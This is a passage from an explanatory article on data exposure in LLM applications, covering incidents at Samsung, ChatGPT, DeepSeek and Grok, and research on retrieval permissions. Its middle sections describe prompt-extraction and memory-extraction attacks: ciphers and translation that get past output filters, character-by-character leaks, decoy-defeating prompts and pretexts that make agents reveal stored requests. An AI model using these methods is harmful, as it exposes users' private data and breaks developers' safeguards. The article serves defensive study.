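Samsung had lost control of its information, and to Samsung, OpenAI was an unauthorised recipient. But ChatGPT had only received text that its users chose to send. OpenAI had no programming mistake to correct, so this is misuse rather than a product weakness in CWE's sense. It was up to Samsung to apply remedies such as clearer rules, an approved business account or a filter on outgoing text. If Samsung had installed a filter to block outgoing source code and the filter had let it through, the filter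 would have had a weakness.

If a provider stores, reviews and trains on prompts as its terms allow, this usually isn't a product weakness. A software patch can't change those terms, so a company that dislikes them needs a different contract.

People like Ines never accepted the provider's terms, so CWE-213, the entry on incompatible policies, may apply if the developer ignored their expectations. The hospital's application may also send more data than it needs to. If it attaches Ines's full record to a question about one tablet, the application itself has the flaw described in CWE-201.

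The clearest product weakness is a system that shows a prompt to someone not authorised by either the contract or the user's settings. The cause is a mistake in code or configuration that someone can fix.

OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* has a broader scope than CWE-200. It includes the risk that users unintentionally provide sensitive data that a model later reveals, and it advises application owners to train users, publish clear retention policies and let people opt out of having their data used to train models. This scope suits a list of risks, because application owners have to deal with careless users as well as faulty code. CWE catalogues mistakes in products, so it doesn't cover employees' lack of training.

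### Failures in the software around the model

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI attributed this to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library it used to access a cache of user data.

ChatGPT's servers kept a pool of open connections to this store and reused them for different users. A server sent a request over a connection, collected the reply and returned the connection to the pool. If the server cancelled the request after sending it but before collecting the reply, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request to use that connection could receive it. Usually, this caused an error because the leftover data was of the wrong type. But when the type matched, the server accepted another user's data as valid.

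At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancellations. Besides the titles, users may have been able to see the first message of someone else's new conversation. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their details seen by someone else, because this required opening a misdirected email or visiting a particular account page during those hours.

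OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and added a check that data from the store belongs to the user who requested it. The library's bug was also fixed. The language model played no part in the failure. CWE-488 (exposure of data to the wrong session) looks like a better label than CWE-200, as it did for the SvelteKit flaw.

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, searched the public internet for systems belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and within minutes found a database that required no password. Anyone could query it from a web browser. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat histories and secret keys in plain text. Wiz did little more than list the contents, and DeepSeek quickly secured the database after Wiz reported it. The number of entries doesn't show how many people were affected, or whether anyone else had found the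 database first.

DeepSeek made at least two mistakes. It set no password, which let strangers in, and its logs contained sensitive information. MITRE's *CWE-532*, the entry on log files, closely matches the second mistake, although Wiz didn't assign a CWE number. MITRE allows this entry to be used for real vulnerabilities, and its advice includes keeping secrets out of logs, protecting log files from unauthorised access and removing debugging logs before release.

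MITRE's example of an app that logs a user's location shows how easily this happens. When an error occurs, the app writes everything it holds about the user to its log, including the location, which the programmer may never have thought about.

An application built on a language model can make the same mistake on a larger scale, because one instruction to log the request may save the entire context window. MITRE rates automated code analysis as highly effective at finding some cases of CWE-532, the insertion of sensitive information into log files. It can trace a prompt to a log file, but it can't predict whether a patient using the application will type something private.

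A full-prompt log has this weakness when people who don't need the text can read it, or when it holds passwords and keys that nobody needs there. A log kept briefly to monitor abuse, with few readers, may be what the customer agreed to. For most debugging, the hospital could record which documents the assistant retrieved, how long each step took and what errors occurred. It could keep the full text of a few requests in a separate store with tighter access. Engineers would lose some detail when investigating bad answers, but a leaked log would do far less harm.

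A case from early 2026 involved Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* traces the exposure to the app's misconfiguration of Google Firebase, a platform for building mobile apps. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) puts the exposure at 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, citing the independent researcher who found the database. Some users had asked about suicide. Anthropic's deletion policy didn't protect the copies that the app kept of users' conversations with Claude.

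### Shared conversations in search engines

Many chatbots have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page with its own address. Anyone with the address can open the page, so a long, random address works somewhat like a password. That protection fails once a search engine lists the page.

In 2025, OpenAI let people who shared a ChatGPT conversation choose to make it visible to search engines. A notice warned them that their chats could appear in searches. *Fast Company* found more than 4,500 shared conversations on Google, some with names, CVs and confidential work, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI then removed the option and worked to get the existing links out of search results. It acknowledged that it had made accidental sharing too easy.

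Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had no such warning. Nolan (2025), in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot*, reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, which included medical questions, business details and at least one password. When a user pressed the share button, Grok published the link on its website and left it open to search engines. Two users whom *Forbes* contacted hadn't known their chats were public.

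Shared Claude conversations appeared on Google in July 2026. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that it doesn't give search engines lists of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that people who share a conversation make it public. The search that had revealed the chats soon stopped working, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone who already had the link. Nolan also gives a figure of almost 100,000 for the ChatGPT case. The earlier figure counted only what *Fast Company* had found, so the two don't necessarily conflict.

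Grok is the clearest product failure of the three, because the software published the links without telling users. ChatGPT's option is closer to CWE-213, because it worked as OpenAI intended but many users didn't understand what they had agreed to. Anthropic can reasonably argue that its users chose to create a public page. But someone who sends a link to one colleague probably doesn't expect to find the page on Google. Developers can mark a page so that the main search engines leave it out. Links that expire or require the recipient to log in would protect users better.

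### Removing personal data before sending it

The nurse can avoid most of these risks by removing Ines's details from the letter first, because a provider can't store, review or accidentally display details it never receives. OWASP recommends pattern matching to detect and redact confidential content, and many organisations automate this redaction.

The simplest detectors look for fixed patterns. A card number, for example, has a known length and a final digit calculated from the others by a simple formula. Names and addresses have no such pattern, so other detectors use a model trained on documents in which people have marked each name, place and date. A language model can also act as a detector and may catch less obvious details. But if an outside company hosts the model, the hospital has to send that company the unredacted letter.

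Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real identifiers that it finds, and precision is the share of flagged passages that are identifiers. If the letter has 20 identifiers and the detector flags 24 passages, 18 of them correctly, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Making the detector more sensitive usually raises recall but lowers precision.

A detector that finds most identifiers can still leave at least one in most documents. If it finds 95% of identifiers and its misses are independent, it will catch every identifier in a letter containing 20 only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real misses tend to cluster around unusual names or formats, so the actual figure could be quite different. A hospital therefore needs to test a detector on its own letters and count both the identifiers missed and the letters that still identify a patient.

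Even finding and removing every name and number in the letter may not hide who the patient is. If it describes a retired ferry captain who injured her knee at the opening of the town's swimming pool, many of her neighbours could identify her. A detector that looks for names will miss these details, each of which is harmless by itself. Such a detector would also have done little for Samsung, because source code can be secret without containing any personal data.

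Redaction can also make the answer worse. A detector may mistake the "Baker" in "Baker's cyst", a swelling behind the knee, for a person's name and delete it. Removing every date hides whether the operation took place last week or last year. Software can limit this damage by replacing each name with a consistent placeholder and moving all the dates by the same number of days. The hospital can keep a private list of the replacements and use it to restore the real names in the summary.

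Placeholders can't help when the model needs the private fact to answer safely. Ines's stomach ulcer is sensitive health information, but also a strong reason for her to avoid ibuprofen. If the software removes the ulcer from her question about painkillers, the model may give her dangerous advice.

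## Does it count as exposure when a model reveals its system prompt or other hidden context?

Whether revealing hidden context counts as exposure depends on what the context contains. Suppose Ines asks a hospital's assistant about ibuprofen. The model receives her question along with the system prompt, the tool descriptions and perhaps a passage from the hospital's prescribing policy. Some developers also put passwords in this hidden context. If Ines asks the assistant to repeat everything it has read, it may show her all of this text. Security teams disagree about the most common case, in which the assistant reveals only the developer's instructions.

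### What a model can repeat

For *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) assembled 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. One example, for a warehouse's stock control bot, describes functions for checking stock, ordering more and predicting demand. It also includes instructions to check the demand forecast when fewer than 10 units are left, and to reorder if demand is high. Someone with this text could copy much of the service.

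In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) got Claude Code to reveal its entire 6,973-token system prompt simply by asking for it. Its subagents, helpers to which it assigns parts of a job, at first refused to reveal theirs, but did so after the researchers told Claude Code to try an extraction strategy on them.

A model processes its instructions like any other text, so it can quote them just as easily. Training makes a refusal more likely but does not guarantee one.

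### Checking that an extracted prompt is real

A model can also invent a plausible system prompt, so researchers need a way to tell a real one from a fabrication. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) put prompts they already knew into a model's context window, one at a time, and sent up to 105 requests to reveal each one. They wrote five of the requests by hand, and GPT-4 produced the other 100 as paraphrases. An extraction counted as approximately correct if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. By that measure, they recovered 86% of prompts from GPT-4 and at least two thirds from each of the 11 models they tested.

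An outsider without the original prompt can check an extraction by comparing the model's answers to different requests. If many of them contain the same text, the model probably isn't making it up. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to assess extractions this way, and its high-confidence judgements were correct more than 90% of the time on most of the models. They then extracted the prompt of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a version of which was public. The extracted text closely matched the public version, apart from a few missing sentences and one extra. The same differences appeared in several languages, so it's plausible that Anthropic had changed the prompt in the meantime.

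Zheng and colleagues used agreement in the same way on 41 commercial models in January 2026. Their agent chose among 28 techniques and succeeded if its results were consistent enough. It succeeded on all 41 models, and 33 of them required only one request to describe their own instructions. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, so the researchers could compare the extracted version with the published one. The two scored 0.89 for similarity of meaning, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

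The extractions from all 41 models revealed less than that count suggests. Only Grok reproduced its prompt word for word, and 68% of the extractions contained little beyond the model's name and general principles such as being helpful and honest. A model could describe itself that way every time without any system prompt, because its training covers the same information. Eleven of the models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of these never named the right one, so a consistent answer can still be false. The researchers also accessed the models through an interface where developers normally supply the system prompt themselves, so some models may have had little hidden text to reveal.

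Their tests on finished products are better evidence. The public source code of Gemini CLI, Google's programming assistant, includes its prompt, and the extracted version scored 0.87 when compared with the original. The average across five such products was 0.70.

A similarity score can be misleading even when the original prompt is available for comparison. Li and colleagues describe a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming meetings. A version that tells the agent to *refuse* to do this scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scores 27. They therefore also count how many of the prompt's key terms, such as the names of functions and constraints, appear in the extracted text. Their best attack on chatbots running GPT-4o recovered an average of 31% of these terms. In a trial with an older attack, extraction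 became harder as prompts grew longer and more structured.

### The dispute over secrecy

Many companies build products on a model that anyone can rent, so the prompt may be the most valuable part they wrote themselves. Zhang and colleagues point out that people even buy and sell prompts on online marketplaces. 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI systems, lists prompt extraction as a category of vulnerability, partly because companies want to protect a competitive advantage. (Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders who report security flaws.)

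An extracted system prompt may also help attackers plan further attacks. If it permits detailed answers in an "educational context", for example, an attacker can pose as a teacher. Li and colleagues tried to measure this advantage on GPT-4o by using prompt injection to make the chatbot print a sentence of their choice. The injection worked 13% of the time without the extracted prompt and 77% of the time with it.

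That is a large difference, but a change in wording may account for some of it. The version without the extracted prompt bluntly told the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, while the other used a gentler request and then added the extracted text. One of the older extraction methods recovered less than 1% of the key terms, yet its output still raised the success rate to 41%, which knowledge of the real prompt can hardly explain.

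The opposing view is that developers should never have relied on secrecy. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises them not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. An attacker can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application and seeing what it refuses. In 2026, OWASP broadened the entry to all hidden context. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a security software company, the new edition tells developers to assume users can discover anything in that context.

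Some developers have little to lose when a model reveals its system prompt, because they already publish their prompts. xAI has released prompts, and those of OpenAI's programming assistant Codex CLI and of Gemini CLI are in the tools' open source code.

Bug bounty rules also suggest that large companies don't regard extraction as serious in itself. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, pays up to $30,000 for some flaws but typically pays nothing for attacks that aim to leak the system prompt. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. Its newer programme for AI products pays up to $15,000 for extracting sensitive data, SecurityWeek reports. Microsoft (2023) likewise based the severity of a leak on how sensitive the data was, and gave the system prompt as an example of such data.

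Most AI vendors don't specify which AI problems are in or out of scope for security reports. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% do, and that 44% don't mention AI in their policies at all. Someone who extracts a prompt from one of these vendors' products can't easily tell whether the company considers it a flaw.

OWASP has the better advice for system designers, because a developer who assumes the prompt will leak has less to fear when it does. But revealing a prompt can still count as exposure, because MITRE counts business secrets as sensitive information, and a secret that is easy to discover can still be worth money to its owner.

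### Four things a prompt might contain

The hospital's instruction to use plain language isn't sensitive, because patients can see its effect in every answer and reading it harms nobody. A company that sells a carefully written persona might have good reason to hide the exact wording. A verbatim copy could expose the company's business information, though it would not put its users at risk.

Whether revealing a business rule counts as exposure depends on the rule. OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt contains a daily transaction limit of $5,000. If the bank tells its customers about the limit, the chatbot exposes nothing by repeating it. Knowing the limit helps an attacker exceed it only if the model alone enforces it, and a bank should enforce it in the software that moves the money. However, the prompt of a shop's chatbot might contain the largest discount the chatbot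 may offer. A customer who extracts that figure will ask for that discount, so revealing it is an exposure. The shop could keep the maximum in separate software that approves or rejects each offer.

Suppose a hospital's system prompt contains an access rule, such as an instruction to refuse requests for information about other patients. An attacker gains little from reading the rule. But if nothing else protects the other patients' records, the hospital has a serious weakness even if no one ever extracts the prompt. To fix it, the hospital has to add a permission check to the application.

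An API key is the clearest case, because revealing it to a user is an exposure under any reading of CWE-200. The key works as a password that one program uses to call another, and anyone who has it may be able to use the service directly, without the assistant's restrictions. The hospital has to cancel the key and keep its replacement in the application. The model doesn't need to read the new key, because the application can attach it to a request after the model has produced the tool call.

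### A contest to keep a secret

A contest at SaTML, a conference on machine learning security, tested whether a developer could leave the key in the prompt and tell the model to protect it (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*).

Each defending team had to protect a six-character secret in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. The team could write further instructions, add a Python program that altered or blocked replies, and use another language model as a second filter. The organisers also checked that each defence could still handle ordinary requests, since a chatbot that refuses everything never leaks. Teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 passed.

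Attackers could first practise on each defence without limit, using random secrets. They then had to extract a fixed secret, and the organisers limited and scored their attempts. Across 137,063 conversations, attackers broke every defence at least once, but only 4% of the conversations succeeded, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams extracted nothing.

The best defences put decoy secrets in the prompt. Attackers noticed that the same strings kept coming back and told the model to ignore those decoys. Some filters deleted the secret and changed the capitalisation of everything else, in case part of the secret got through. In response, attackers asked for one character per line, each labelled as upper case, lower case or a digit. One team asked the model to help protect the secret by writing a script that would censor each of its characters, and the script often contained the secret.

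Persistence also helped attackers. About 15% of successful conversations included four or more attacker messages, compared with 6% of unsuccessful ones. A test that sends only one message per conversation will therefore miss some leaks.

The contest was artificial in that the model did not need the secret for any task. In a real deployment, the obvious defence would be to leave the secret out of the model's context.

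### Instructions and filters

Both models in the contest are old, and developers now train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's messages, and the user's messages over tool output. This should help when a user tries to override an instruction to keep the prompt private. It may help less when the user asks an innocent question, such as which topics the assistant can discuss, because an honest answer paraphrases the prompt without appearing to break any rule.

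Newer models' prompts seem harder to extract. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns to extract a prompt from models that companies keep on their own servers, and 1.3 turns from models that hobbyists had fine-tuned. OpenAI's GPT models took the most turns. But these groups differ in many ways, so the figures don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the instruction hierarchy.

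The researchers also gave known system prompts to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. Adding a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered the average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt by only 6%, from 0.72 to 0.68, although it rose slightly for Claude. A longer instruction that described the known attacks and how to respond lowered the average by 18%.

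Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result on GPT-4o, where a simple instruction cut the share of key terms that their best attack recovered from 50% to 15%. Overall similarity fell only from 81 to 73 out of 100. Zheng and colleagues measured only overall similarity, so the two studies may not conflict. An instruction may protect many of the details even though the gist still leaks. But Li and colleagues hadn't designed their attack to get around such a defence, and an attacker who adapted might do better.

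OWASP prefers a check outside the model, which doesn't depend on whether the model follows instructions. The simplest check compares each reply with the system prompt and blocks any reply that repeats part of it. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that blocked replies sharing five consecutive words with the prompt, and it completely stopped their original attack on GPT-4.

They then asked models to put a symbol between the words or to write the prompt in a simple cipher. With these disguises, they recovered 68% to 80% of the prompts in each collection from the largest Llama 2 model, despite the filter. The much weaker Alpaca-7B revealed almost nothing, because it couldn't follow the instructions well enough. A more capable model can disguise text in more ways, so this kind of filter becomes less useful as models improve. Translation also worked on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which revealed its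 prompt in Japanese after the same request in English had failed.

An attacker may not need a disguise, because a model can reveal its prompt without quoting it. Suppose the hospital's prompt says "Staff may take 15% off private scans if a patient complains about the price." If the assistant tells a patient that complaining could save them about a seventh of the cost, it has revealed the rule without repeating five words in a row. A patient could also narrow down the discount by asking whether it is above 10%, then whether it is above 20%.

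Another language model can check a reply for meaning and catch some of these cases, but it also makes mistakes. In the SaTML contest, one of the three winning defences used its second model only to restore capital letters, because the model made unwanted changes when given harder tasks. Current models would probably do better, but a filter that checks each reply separately can still miss a secret that a user collects over many replies.

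Exact matching is still useful for API keys and passwords, which can't be paraphrased. It can catch an accidental leak, but a determined user could get around it by asking for the key one character at a time.

### Reasoning traces

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Some applications show this reasoning trace to the user, and others hide it or only store it in a log. If a developer checks only the final answer, private information can leak through the trace.

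Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Leaky Thoughts*, studied 13 open models acting as personal assistants. They created 20 fictional people with 26 personal details each and asked about every detail in eight situations, for 4,160 tests. In one test, the assistant is booking a restaurant table and must decide whether to reveal the user's age. The researchers told the models to use placeholders such as "name" or "address" in their reasoning instead of the real details.

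The models mostly ignored this. Across the eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of traces contained at least one real detail, and even the best model used placeholders in only 5% of its traces. In a sample of traces that leaked, about three quarters of the leaks were simple recall, in which the model wrote down the age it had been asked about while considering whether to share it.

Sensitive information in a model's reasoning trace is exposed only when someone unauthorised reads it. Green and colleagues found two ways this can happen. The models sometimes continued reasoning in their answers, in 5.6% of cases on average and 26% for the worst model. An attacker could also ask a model to repeat its reasoning, which in about a quarter of the tests revealed at least one detail that asking for the system prompt had not.

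When the researchers had three of the models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models kept private details out of their answers more often, by about 10 percentage points. But the share of reasoning traces with private details rose by about 12 points. Someone who tested only the answers would conclude that privacy had improved.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) found the same pattern with confidential records about other people. Across four families of models, between 3% and 49% of replies revealed protected information in the reasoning alone. Turning reasoning on reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked records from 55% to 42%, but the share of replies with leaks was 65% when the reasoning traces were included. Gemma 4 31B leaked records in only 3% of replies. Telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made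 no significant difference. Most models also reasoned in English about records in German, French or Italian, so a filter searching for the original wording could miss the translation.

Green and colleagues tried replacing private details in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer. Answers became 3 percentage points more private on average, but the models shared 8 points fewer of the details they should have shared.

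Both studies used models whose reasoning anyone can read, but many commercial services hide it. Hiding it does help, and when Li and colleagues showed the user only the final answer, without the reasoning or tool calls, the system prompt also became harder to extract. But if the hospital logs the hidden traces, that log needs the same restrictions as a log of the full prompt.

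## How can retrieval and stored memory give one person another's data?

Besides the developer's system prompt, a model's hidden context often contains text about other people. When the model repeats such text to the wrong person, the exposure usually results from a fault in authorisation, the check on who may read what. CWE has separate entries for software that never makes this check (CWE-862, "Missing Authorization") and software that makes it incorrectly (CWE-863, "Incorrect Authorization").

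### Where a document's permissions get lost

In the hospital's records system, every discharge letter has a list of the people who may open it. The indexing program needs an account that can open all the letters so that it can read them and split them into passages. The access list isn't automatically copied with the text, so unless the program attaches the list, or at least the patient's number, to every passage, the index has no record of whose text it holds. Splitting can also separate a warning from the text it protects. For example, a line at the top of a letter may ask staff not to tell the family about a diagnosis that ends up in a different passage.

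A passage's embedding has no record of permissions either, because it represents only the meaning of the text.

To answer Ines's question, the application looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's embedding *q* and a passage's embedding *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in *q* multiplied by the matching number in *d*. The bottom is the length of *q* times the length of *d*, treating each as an arrow. With only two numbers per embedding, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a painkiller leaflet at (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, since both arrows have length 1. A parking leaflet at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0. Real embeddings have far more numbers, such as the 1,536 produced by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.

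The formula does not account for who is asking. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) adds this check, requiring both that a passage be relevant enough and that the access policy permit the user to read it.

Researchers tested retrieval with and without a permission check. They put 300 documents from three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) into one store, then sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked about another's documents. Without the check, 98% to 100% of the queries returned at least one passage the user had no right to see. This isn't surprising, because the search was working as designed. With the check, no query returned such a passage, even when the researchers added prompt injections, and the search took only about 19 milliseconds longer. The check has to run on the server, because a user can tamper with an application on their own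 device and skip it.

### Ten matches, four of them permitted

Suppose ten passages match Ines's question and the context window has room for five. She is allowed to read four of the ten, two from leaflets and two from her own discharge letter. These four rank second, fifth, seventh and tenth. The other six come from other patients' letters. The hospital could filter the passages before the search, filter them afterwards, or give the model unfiltered results and tell it to withhold what Ines shouldn't see.

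| Method | What the search returns | What the model reads | Permitted passages found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before searching | 4 permitted | 4 permitted | 4 of 4 |
| Take the top five, then filter | 2 permitted, 3 forbidden | 2 permitted | 2 of 4 |
| Take the top ten, then filter | 4 permitted, 6 forbidden | 4 permitted | 4 of 4 |
| Take the top five and tell the model to withhold | 2 permitted, 3 forbidden | 2 permitted, 3 forbidden | 2 of 4 |

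Filtering the top five passages afterwards protects the other patients but gives Ines a worse answer. If the passage ranked seventh lists the tablets she takes, the assistant has to answer without it.

Fetching extra passages and then removing those the user may not read works in a small store but not in a large one. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many passages as they needed before filtering. With 100 passages in the store, the search found all the relevant ones the user could read. It found only 10% with 1,000 passages and 0.2% with 50,000, because nearly all the fetched passages belonged to other tenants. Databases that apply the filter during the search avoid this loss.

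Filtering late is also riskier. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it insufficient on its own, because the store has already released the forbidden passages and only the filter keeps them from the model. Many applications use a second model to reorder the results. If this step comes before the filter and an outside company hosts that model, the company receives other patients' letters. In *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026), simulated bugs in an application's filter leaked data in 2 of 1,000 queries, while a database that checked each row itself leaked nothing. The rate of 2 in 1,000 depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate, but it shows how a filter can fail occasionally and still pass a quick test.

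Filtering early can make a search miss permitted passages. Large stores usually have an index that links similar embeddings, and the search follows these links towards the embeddings closest to the question instead of comparing it with every passage. If most of the linked passages are forbidden, the search may not reach permitted ones further along. One remedy is to group passages by who may read them, but some then have to appear in several groups. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) proposes ways to copy and merge such groups within a fixed storage budget. A hospital could also keep its most sensitive records, such as psychiatric notes, in a separate store.

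Telling the model to withhold text is the weakest option, because the other patients' letters are already in the context window. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. In the hospital cases, an average of 15 people share one assistant, and a relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. GPT-5.4 received the whole history, the access rules and the identity of the person asking. It still failed on 10.4% of the hospital requests that it should have refused or answered only in part, and on 33.9% of those in the office. (A failure could be a leak or simply an answer where the model should have refused.)

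Some of the leaks were indirect. In one test, a relative asked the assistant whether a chart was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. Two of the memory systems tested, running on GPT-4o-mini, marked their replies as redacted but confirmed one of the two options.

Adding the access rules to the retrieval step cut GPT-5.4's failure rate in the hospital setting from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions it answered properly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In the office setting, the failure rate fell by about 10 percentage points without a drop in properly answered questions, so stricter checks don't always make an assistant less useful.

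*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems, describes a filter called ARBITER that uses a model to decide which passages suit a user's role. ARBITER scored 0.89 on a measure that combines precision and recall, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. If the hospital already has an accurate list of who may read a letter, it gains nothing by using a model to decide.

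Agents that search company systems on their own may read a record before checking their permission. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), giving agents a checklist removed nearly all of these premature reads, and every model then succeeded on at least 97% of the tasks with restricted records. The checklist is a useful second layer, but the records system still has to deny access when an agent doesn't follow it.

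### Permissions that are out of date or too generous

A filter that works correctly can still expose data if its permissions are out of date. For example, if a nurse moves from the orthopaedic ward to another hospital department, the records system may remove the nurse's access that morning. But the index keeps its own copy of the permissions on every passage, and if it updates only overnight, the nurse can read orthopaedic letters through the assistant for the rest of the day. This is incorrect authorisation (CWE-863), because the software checks permissions, but against an outdated copy.

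Updating the copied permissions immediately helps, although one change may affect thousands of passages. The application could instead check permissions for each passage in the records system before using it, which is slower but always current. It could also label passages with a group such as "orthopaedic staff" and look up who belongs to that group when someone logs in, so the index doesn't have to be rewritten whenever a person changes jobs.

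Retrieval can also expose documents that were shared too widely, even when the permission check works, because the permissions themselves are wrong. For example, a manager may have mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago. Few people would have found it while they needed to know which folder it was in, but an assistant that searches every file an employee can open will find it when someone asks what the finance director earns.

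Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Microsoft's office software, exposed many companies to this problem at once because it searches SharePoint, where they keep shared files. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of guardrails when Copilot launched staggering.

Showing an employee information may count as exposure even if the sharing settings already gave them access, because MITRE's definition requires "explicit" authorisation and a setting that nobody meant to choose is weak evidence of that. But the assistant only revealed an existing mistake, and the closest entry for the cause is probably CWE-732, which covers incorrect permissions on an important resource. The company should correct the sharing settings, and it can block the assistant from old folders until someone has reviewed them.

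### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised some emails that companies had labelled "confidential" and covered with data loss prevention policies, which are rules meant to stop software from processing or sending sensitive material. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes this to a code error that affected users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected, though a sent reply may include the message it answers.

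*Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) reports that the fault came to light on 21 January. *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February and said it had released a fix. Microsoft also said nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because people can normally read their own sent emails and drafts. Intelligibberish objects that the statement misses the reason companies use these labels.

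Both points can be right because they concern different actors. Microsoft was talking about the employees who read the summaries. The companies' policies also restricted Copilot itself, which processed text they had excluded. The incident is a poor example of one person receiving another's data, but a good example of incorrect authorisation, because the software failed to apply existing rules in two folders.

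A label such as "Highly Confidential" may not block Copilot even when the software works properly, because there may be no policy that enforces the label in Copilot. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check whether such a policy exists and what rights the label grants.

### Extracting a document store through questions

An outsider can get documents from a store without breaking into it if the assistant will repeat them. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues extracted private documents from retrieval systems with requests such as "Please repeat all the context". *Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most such attacks have two parts. The first is a topic, such as diabetes, which makes the search return passages about it. The second is a command to repeat those passages. An attacker can extract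 one part of the store after another by changing the topic.

The attack can fail if the search keeps returning the same few passages or if the model refuses to repeat them. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) say in *ALDEN* that earlier attacks usually extracted little data for the effort involved. Their attack estimates which topics the store covers and uses the estimate to choose more varied questions.

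Filtering a model's answers gives limited protection. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed text matching the source documents, using 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. Without the filter, models often copied passages of 20 tokens from documents they weren't supposed to quote. The filter reduced this copying to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt each to the previous replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

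Of the 118 papers in the survey, 92% reported that their defence improved protection, but only 11 tested it against an attacker who could ask several questions and adapt to the answers.

If the application filters passages by permission before the model sees them, these attacks can return only what the attacker was already allowed to read. That might still matter to a publisher whose subscribers are allowed to ask about its books but not copy them. In the hospital, an attack can reveal another patient's letter only if authorisation is missing or incorrect, however the request is worded.

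### Extracting an agent's memory

An agent's memory often works like a document store, except that its contents come from earlier conversations. Some agents save each request with the steps that solved it, then retrieve similar cases as examples for new requests. If all users share one memory, the agent can retrieve one user's request while answering another's.

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents running GPT-4o. One helped clinicians query health records and the other shopped online. Each had 200 past requests in memory. For each new request, the medical agent retrieved the four most similar past requests, and the shopping agent retrieved three.

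A plain request to repeat everything tends to fail on agents, because the context window also contains long instructions and the agent may produce code or clicks instead of text. The attacker therefore specified what to reveal and how to deliver it. With the shopping agent, the attacker claimed to have lost the earlier examples and asked the agent to type them into the website's search box.

The researchers sent each agent 30 such prompts. They extracted 50 different requests from the medical agent (25% of its memories) and 26 from the shopping agent (13%). More than 80% of the prompts made the agent reveal every request it had retrieved. The main limit was that different prompts kept retrieving the same memories, so the 30 prompts retrieved only 55 different requests from the medical agent's memory.

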